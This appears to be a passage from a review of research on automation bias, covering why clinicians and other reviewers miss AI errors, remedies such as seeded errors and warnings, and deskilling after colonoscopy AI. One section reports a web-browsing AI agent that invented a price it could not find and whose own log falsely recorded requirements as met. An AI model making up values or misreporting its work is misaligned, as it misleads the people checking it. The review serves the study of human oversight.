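Hospitals also count on clinicians to notice when a working system starts to fail. Schlicker and colleagues simulated this kind of failure with recordings of heart sounds. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recordings through headphones, looked at two visual displays of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal. An AI gave its own classification, and according to the instructions, it had been 96% accurate in earlier testing.

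The researchers had in fact set the AI's answers by hand. The answers were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered and rated their confidence first, as cognitive forcing requires, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Their first answers also measured unaided performance.

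With the AI's help, participants were right on 81.5% of the first ten recordings, below the AI's 90%. On the second and third sets of ten, they did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided. On the last ten, their accuracy fell to 58.3%, again below the unaided level. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly during the experiment, so the recordings had not become harder. The mismatched displays can't explain much of the decline either, at least among participants who gave an unaided answer first, because they saw the same displays both times.

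The AI got all of the last ten recordings wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they disagreed with it. Their accuracy of 58.3% therefore means they rejected nearly six in ten of its answers on those recordings. Yet most did not conclude that the AI was failing. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted afterwards that it had become less reliable, and the number rose to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

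Simple arithmetic suggests why a decline is hard to notice. A reviewer who never learns the right answers sees only how often the AI disagrees with them. Suppose the reviewer working alone is right on a share *q* of cases, the AI is right on a share *r*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in a share *q*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *q*) of cases. For a reviewer who is right 75% of the time (a figure chosen for illustration), the four stages of the experiment would look like this:

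| AI's correct answers out of 10 | AI's errors | Expected disagreements with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

The AI makes four times as many errors in the second stage as in the first, but the reviewer disagrees with it only one and a half times as often. With ten cases at each stage, chance could easily hide that increase. The increase is smaller for less accurate reviewers, and a reviewer who is right half of the time would disagree with the AI on half of the cases however bad it became. The final collapse should have been easier to notice, although by then participants may have come to see frequent disagreement as normal.

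Participants also couldn't tell from a disagreement alone whether they or the AI had made the mistake, and they may have blamed themselves. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third set of recordings, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the last set. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI. The case for this rests mainly on timing. By the end, confidence in the final answers had dropped about as much as trust in the AI, from 3.39 to 3.04 and from 3.40 to 3.03 respectively on five-point scales.

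Cognitive forcing, which made participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. On the last ten recordings, participants who answered first were right in 52.1% of their final answers, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Individuals varied widely, and with 24 people in each group, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for this gap of roughly −2 to 27 points. That interval leaves little room for a benefit in this part of the experiment, but it doesn't establish that answering first did harm. Still, participants who answered first replaced some of their own right answers with the AI's wrong ones.

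Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians. The results held when the researchers took work experience into account, but the study could have missed a fairly large difference between groups this small. Few participants had used digital recordings of heart sounds before. The participants also knew little about each patient beyond age group and sex, whereas a physician in a clinic could examine the patient again or order an ultrasound.

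The breakdown was also unusual, because a real system would rarely go from 90% to zero within 40 patients. A real system might fail only for certain patients or on certain days, and physicians would probably find such failures harder to notice than this one, especially when they are tired or short of time. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that because hospitals and developers can follow results across many patients, they should monitor the systems too.

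### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians in practice get some feedback on whether the advice was right, and Jones and colleagues found that such feedback can make a large difference. In one of their experiments, a language model argued for the wrong answer to five questions in a row. Participants who saw the correct answer after each question accepted the fifth wrong answer 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who didn't. Without feedback, participants accepted a wrong fifth answer 38% of the time when the model had been right on the first four, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

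A physician can seldom tell from one patient's outcome whether advice was good, because patients may or may not recover after either good or bad advice. The physician has to compare many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could do this. In two online experiments, 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

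The patients' labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 out of 100 for both groups. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Patients given the drug | Physicians' rating of effectiveness | Correct rating |
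|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and only because of this, at the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of those patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would have seen the AI's prediction come true. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

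The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because patients in both groups recovered at the same rate whether or not they received the drug. On average, the physicians left about 19 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. Even so, they rated the drug moderately effective for that group and more effective for the other.

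It was reasonable for the physicians to defer to the labels somewhat, since nothing in the instructions suggested that the labels might be wrong. Vinas and colleagues say that participants probably assumed the AI had already been validated. The disease and the drug were also invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to draw on and lacked much of what normally distinguishes them from laypeople. The experiments therefore test how physicians learn from outcomes more than how they use their expertise.

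They also bear on the objection by Zwaan and colleagues. Vinas's team had earlier run the same task with members of the public, without explicitly saying that the labels came from an AI, and got similar results. People may have trouble abandoning a classification they are given, whether or not it comes from a machine.

### Lower trust, but no rejection

Clinicians can sense that something is wrong with a recommendation and still accept it. In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 registered nurses and nine physicians each assessed 21 vignettes of common adult complaints. Each vignette came with a diagnosis and a recommendation written by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation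 and rated their trust in it, its transparency and how likely they were to act on it.

They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). This means they made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 52% if they had rejected everything. Their combined trust rating was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones on a seven-point scale. They gave these ratings before learning whether the AI was right, so they must have picked up on something in the cases or the advice. But their doubt was often too weak to lead to a rejection, and the averages don't show whether the people who accepted a particular wrong recommendation had doubted it.

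Unlike the participants in the heart-sound experiment, these nurses and physicians learned after every vignette whether the AI had been right, and they gained or lost points. This feedback doesn't seem to have made them much stricter. The first wrong recommendation came after four right ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted about 51% of the wrong recommendations that followed. The later vignettes may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the feedback had no effect, but the result contrasts with the large effect that Jones and colleagues found. An adviser that is always wrong is probably much easier to learn about than one that is wrong half of the time.

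The 50% figure warrants caution. Nobody checked the participants' credentials, and most were nurses, who often don't make such diagnoses on their own. Half the participants had only 45 seconds for each vignette. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections, but leaving those out changes the figures only slightly, to 51.7% of wrong recommendations accepted and 13.2% of right ones rejected.

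### From vignettes to patients

Vignettes are well suited to comparing groups of reviewers. Researchers can randomly assign participants to right or wrong advice and attribute the difference in scores to the advice. A hospital could not ethically give physicians wrong advice about real patients.

The experiments are much less suited to predicting how many patients will be harmed. That depends on how often the system is wrong, how often the reviewer accepts the error, and how often nobody else catches it in time. Suppose a model is wrong about one patient in 50, reviewers accept half of its errors, and a pharmacist, a test result or a second visit exposes half of the accepted errors in time. An error would then reach one patient in 200. The experiments estimate only how often reviewers accept errors, and they used systems that were wrong far more often than one time in 50.

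Written vignettes also leave out part of the physician's work, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which findings to describe. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, used written descriptions of mammograms and ultrasound scans instead of the images, which its discussion lists as a limitation. A physician can't discover from such a description that the AI has overlooked a shadow on the scan. Physicians also have more chances to catch an error with a real patient, because they can ask another question, repeat the examination or wait a day.

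The conditions of an experiment can make physicians better or worse at catching errors than they would be in practice. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per vignette and no other patients waiting, which should have made checking easier. The planted errors may also have been easier to catch than real ones, as with the simulated mammography system. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the physicians may have checked less carefully.

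In the Swedish heart-rhythm study, which examined ordinary practice, physicians failed to correct 40% of the computer's wrong diagnoses. That is not far from the 50% in the nurses' experiment, but the tasks were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence. Hospitals could learn more about their own reviewers by hiding known mistakes, called seeded errors, among verified cases in routine work.

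## Why do trained people miss the errors, and what helps them?

Reviewers often miss errors they are able to catch. When the British mammography readers could see the AI's output, they caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they had worked alone. The cancers were just as visible the second time, so the output had probably changed how the readers searched or how they judged what they saw. The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer who never opened the patient's record needs a reason to open it, but that won't help one who read it and then doubted their own conclusion.

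### Attention, workload and effort

People with several tasks tend to look away from the one a machine is handling. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed. They were substantially worse at this when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes, perhaps because constant reliability gave them little reason to check the system. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey linked this kind of complacency to situations where other tasks compete for a person's attention.

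*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) found that people caught fewer of an automated system's failures when they had more to do. The 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because a false alarm shows them where to look.

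Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically when checking was complex, so competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. Checking takes effort, and people try to limit that effort. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

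They then gave 36 other people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

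Participants rarely knew they had checked too little. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. A hospital that asks its reviewers how sure they are would probably learn little about which reports need a second look.

In two other tasks the agent's code visibly failed the checks, which seems to have made people careful for a short time. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the difference remained when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

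### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. A suggestion can change what ambiguous evidence seems to show. In one case from a study of skin images, an AI wrongly labelled a benign mole as melanoma, with accompanying text about the mismatch between the mole's two halves. This gave a reader who might have ignored the slight asymmetry a reason to see it as a sign of cancer.

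The example comes from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the preprint of the skin-image study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They tested whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. 623 lay people distinguished melanomas from moles, and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases. Some participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The others answered with the AI's answer in view, then reconsidered with it hidden.

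Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they misjudged every image that the AI misjudged. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians who received written explanations, it raised the share by 19.0 points.

The evidence for physicians is limited, however, because each of the study's eight combinations of explanation and order included only about 19 of them. The 19-point difference therefore amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, did not differ detectably between the two orders in either group.

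### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

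The usual explanation is that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Demanding stronger evidence is partly rational. Suppose a suspicious sign is ten times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If half of all outputs are wrong, an output with this sign has a 91% chance of being wrong. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is only 9%, and a reviewer who lets the output pass will usually be right. But missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a habit that minimises the number of mistakes can still harm patients.

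Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the routine work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

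The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient would have to come back for tests, which may have made them more willing to report a suspicion. Evans and colleagues argue, however, that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The pattern also matches the laboratory results, in which prevalence was the main thing that changed.

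A second reviewer may not help if both have the same bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give.

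When someone reviews a machine's output, the targets are the machine's errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. The table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment to 1,000 outputs. It is only an illustration, because finding a flaw in a diagnosis is a different task from finding an object in an image.

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share the reviewer misses | Errors caught | Errors missed |
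|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The better machine is still safer, because fewer errors get past the reviewer. At a 1% error rate, even a reviewer who missed every error would let through only ten per 1,000 outputs, compared with the 16 that get through at a 10% error rate. But the reviewer contributes much less. They now read 1,000 outputs to catch seven errors, and if they also wrongly reject 2% of the correct outputs, they lose about 20 good answers. At a 10% error rate, they would lose 18 good answers but catch 84 errors.

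Most experiments on automation bias gave reviewers plenty of errors to find, so the results may overstate how vigilant people are when they work with a system that rarely makes mistakes. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that this effect has persisted despite a wide range of attempts to reduce it.

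### Explanations

Designers have often hoped that reviewers would catch more errors if the software showed its reasons. An early large test of this with clinicians was a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023). In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians assessed written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which tended to report pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

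Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when a heatmap came with them. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted regions that had little to do with the diagnosis, but most clinicians evidently didn't take this as a warning.

Heatmaps are hard to interpret, so a written explanation might work better. Xu and colleagues compared four versions of the AI's advice: the prediction alone, and the prediction with a heatmap, similar images, or a paragraph written by a language model. Each lay participant saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them.

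| Change in lay people's accuracy | Prediction alone | Prediction with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Over all images | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose by an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right and fell by an extra 6.5 points when it was wrong, so the explanations raised overall accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The explanations helped overall because they increased trust in an AI that was right on most images.

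Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 points from the prediction with a written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise and suggest that physicians test an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople treat it as new evidence.

But the physicians had to name the disease from a photograph, with no information about the patient, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, its advice could spoil only roughly one in nine of their answers on those images. Their low accuracy also complicates the measure of deference, because about three in four physicians who ignored the AI completely would still misdiagnose all of the two or three images that the AI got wrong,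 and so count as deferential.

That may also help explain why the results differed from those of the trial in Pakistan, where physicians did well when the advice was right, so their accuracy could drop much further when it was wrong. In the skin study, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), which might help them decide when to ask a colleague.

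### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing tries to stop reviewers from accepting an answer without thinking about it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 online participants, who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received suggestions with explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which would be a problem for a hospital trying to introduce one.

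Kunar tested a similar idea using software that marked possible cancers on mammograms and 20 students who had no training in reading them. Each student read 1,000 images with the marks visible from the start. In another 1,000, they answered first, then saw the marks and answered again. One image in ten contained a cancer. Students missed 29% of the cancers when they saw the marks from the start and 21% when they answered first, with no increase in false alarms.

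The benefit came from images where the software had marked the wrong place. When it had marked the cancer correctly, students who answered first missed more cancers than those who saw the mark immediately. Answering first seems to have made students stick to their own view, whether the software was right or wrong. Kunar found no overall difference in the sensitivity index (d′), a measure of how well people tell cancers from healthy tissue.

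Making the advice optional worked less well. In another experiment, students could choose whether to see the marks after their first look, and they chose to see them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which readers who expected to see the marks later looked at less of the image on their first look, apparently because they relied on the software to catch what they missed.

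In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, answering first did not help participants resist a failing AI, perhaps because the evidence was less clear. Kunar placed each cancer where it was clearly distinguishable once a person looked straight at it, so a student who searched properly would have good reason to trust their own answer. A faint murmur can remain ambiguous however carefully a person listens. Participants who answered first therefore had an opinion, but may have had little reason to prefer it to that of an AI advertised as highly accurate.

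They were also already thinking, since they rejected most of the AI's answers by the end, so they probably lacked confidence in their own judgement. Cognitive forcing makes people form a judgement but doesn't help them tell whether it is sound. It therefore seems best suited to tasks in which looking carefully is enough to find the right answer. The experiments can't prove this because they differed in too many other ways, including the participants, the AI's error rate and what the researchers compared cognitive forcing with.

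### Warnings and better displays

Another approach is to tell reviewers which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, some of whom had run the earlier trial in Pakistan. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation.

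Physicians who received these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by about 14 points, so this gain could offset perhaps half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different physicians.

The trial tested more than a nudge, however, because the ratings came from three language models made by different developers. In effect, the physicians received a second opinion on every recommendation. They may have looked harder at the cases with a warning, or simply trusted the warning. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, or separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights.

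The result also depends on whether the other models detect the error. They would probably still answer correctly when a researcher has planted an error in one model's advice. But if a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because the case is unusual or the medical literature is misleading, the others may make the same mistake and show the physician a green light. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

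Designers can also try to make the evidence easier to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that browses the web and records its steps. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

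The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. People can easily recognise a sensible plan, but that doesn't help them notice a price the agent made up while carrying it out.

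For the third study, the researchers built the list into a new display with links to the supporting evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

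People rejected wrong answers faster and felt surer of themselves, but their accuracy hardly changed. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. A likely reason is that the green ticks next to the requirements were based on the agent's own record, so if the agent falsely reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A summary based on the record of the system under review can repeat that system's mistakes and make them more convincing.

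### Paying people to stay alert

All these remedies assume that the reviewer is willing to make the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two researchers at the Wharton business school, argue that employers must pay more for careful checking as AI improves, because a reviewer whose AI is almost always right does nearly as well by approving everything. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises their argument, an employer might then rationally do without the reviewer, delay the better AI, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

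Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In the simplest case, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes an effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches a share *e* of its errors. The effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2. If the employer pays *R* for every correct output, the effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *e*. The reviewer does best by choosing *e* = *R* × *p*.

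To make the reviewer catch half of the errors, the employer must therefore set *R* at 0.5/*p*. That is 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Most of this money goes to the reviewer for outputs that the AI got right anyway. Yin and colleagues show that more sophisticated pay formulas have the same problem as long as pay depends only on, and rises with, the accuracy of the final outputs.

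The proposed solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5% of the outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the reviewer again chooses to catch half of the errors, but the choice no longer depends on *p*. The expected bonus is only 0.25 per output, compared with about 50 under the first scheme when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The reviewer must not be able to tell which outputs contain planted errors, or they will check only those outputs.

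The model leaves out much of what motivates a professional, including fines from the employer. A fine for each missed error would also have to grow as errors became rarer, but the reviewer would seldom pay it, so its expected cost need not rise. Malpractice liability works somewhat like this. Physicians may also check carefully because they care about the patient. However, an employer may not be able to create a sense of responsibility by telling reviewers they are accountable, which had no significant effect on the pilots in the cockpit experiments of the 1990s.

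Planting cases in real work is feasible, at least on a small scale. None of the 14 radiologists in Evans's study reported recognising an inserted mammogram as out of place. Frequent practice on known cases may also weaken the low-prevalence effect directly. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 users of an online platform where people compete to label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Users also received test images with feedback on their answers, and either 20% or 50% of those were cancerous, depending on the group.

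Users who saw more cancerous cells in the test images missed fewer in the unlabelled ones, but they also raised more false alarms. The practice apparently made them more willing to report cancer, which may be worthwhile in screening. Similar practice would help reviewers of AI advice catch more errors, but they would also reject more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

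### Which remedies have replicated?

None of these remedies has yet been shown in repeated independent trials to help professionals catch more of a machine's errors without also rejecting more of its right answers. The clearest recurring result is that explanations don't reliably protect people from wrong advice. This was true of heatmaps shown to hospital clinicians, of written explanations shown to lay people, and in the earlier study of hiring decisions.

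Answering before seeing the AI's advice has reduced reliance on wrong advice in more than one experiment, but the clearest benefits were among students and online participants, and the heart-sound experiment found none. The traffic lights helped physicians in one trial, run by the team that proposed them. The redesigned display for agents did not improve accuracy in its only controlled test. Balanced practice changed people's errors in a field experiment, but on an image-labelling platform rather than in a clinic.

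A hospital that wants to act now could reasonably begin with seeded errors. Even if the bonus scheme remains theoretical, the hospital could use seeded errors to test whether any of the other remedies works on its own staff.

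## Does working with automation weaken the skill needed to check it?

Warnings, better displays and seeded errors can help only reviewers who are able to do the task themselves. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself undermines this ability. Designers automate the routine work and leave people the abnormal cases, which are usually the hardest. But people learn to handle hard cases by doing routine work, and they need to keep doing it to maintain that skill. After years of watching a machine, an operator may therefore have to take over when something has gone wrong, with little recent practice. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Gan and Gan apply this argument to people who check automated output.

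A physician who does badly without the software may have lost a skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always had the software may never have learned the skill. Or the physician may still have the skill but not be using it, like the British mammography readers who, when using AI, overlooked cancers they had caught without it. We can't tell these apart from one low score, but the remedies differ. A physician who has stopped using a skill can start again by making the effort, one who has lost it needs practice, and one who never had it needs teaching.

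### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are often judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the rate before and after four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen.

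The clinics introduced the software in November and December 2021 for a randomised trial, using it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore see how doctors performed without AI once they were using it regularly. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main comparison covered only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in about three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics, though by very different amounts. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31%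 lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. If they were missing more growths, these were probably mostly the less dangerous ones, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

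On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which was more than the 22.4% on days without AI but less than the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials also switched between working with and without it, which could have lowered their detection rate without AI. This could explain only part of the benefit in the trial with 685 patients, where the gap was more than 14 percentage points.

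### Lost skill, less effort or different patients?

All four clinics introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the detection rate. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the spare capacity to examine people on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

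The results on days with AI give some reason to suspect that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rate with and without AI. In pooled trials, AI raised the rate by about eight points, yet the Polish doctors did no better with AI than they had previously done without it. But lost skill could also have lowered both rates, because the software can only mark what the doctor brings into the camera's view.

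The doctors always knew whether the software was on, so they may also have put less effort into searching on days when it was off. A record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel might have shown this, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't have one. They do cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, which suggests that it can change how they search.

The speed of the decline makes changed habits or effort seem more likely than lost ability. The study included an average of only about 39 colonoscopies with AI per doctor. Doctors with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma so quickly, but they could have got used to waiting for the software to mark one.

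In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. This is possible, but the letter contains no evidence that the Polish doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

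### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
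|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 therefore looks unlikely, although a smaller loss is possible and the two studies measured slightly different things. The experienced doctors had gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

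The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days and not others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. But when a hospital's software breaks down, its doctors need to perform well that same day, so even a temporary decline could harm patients.

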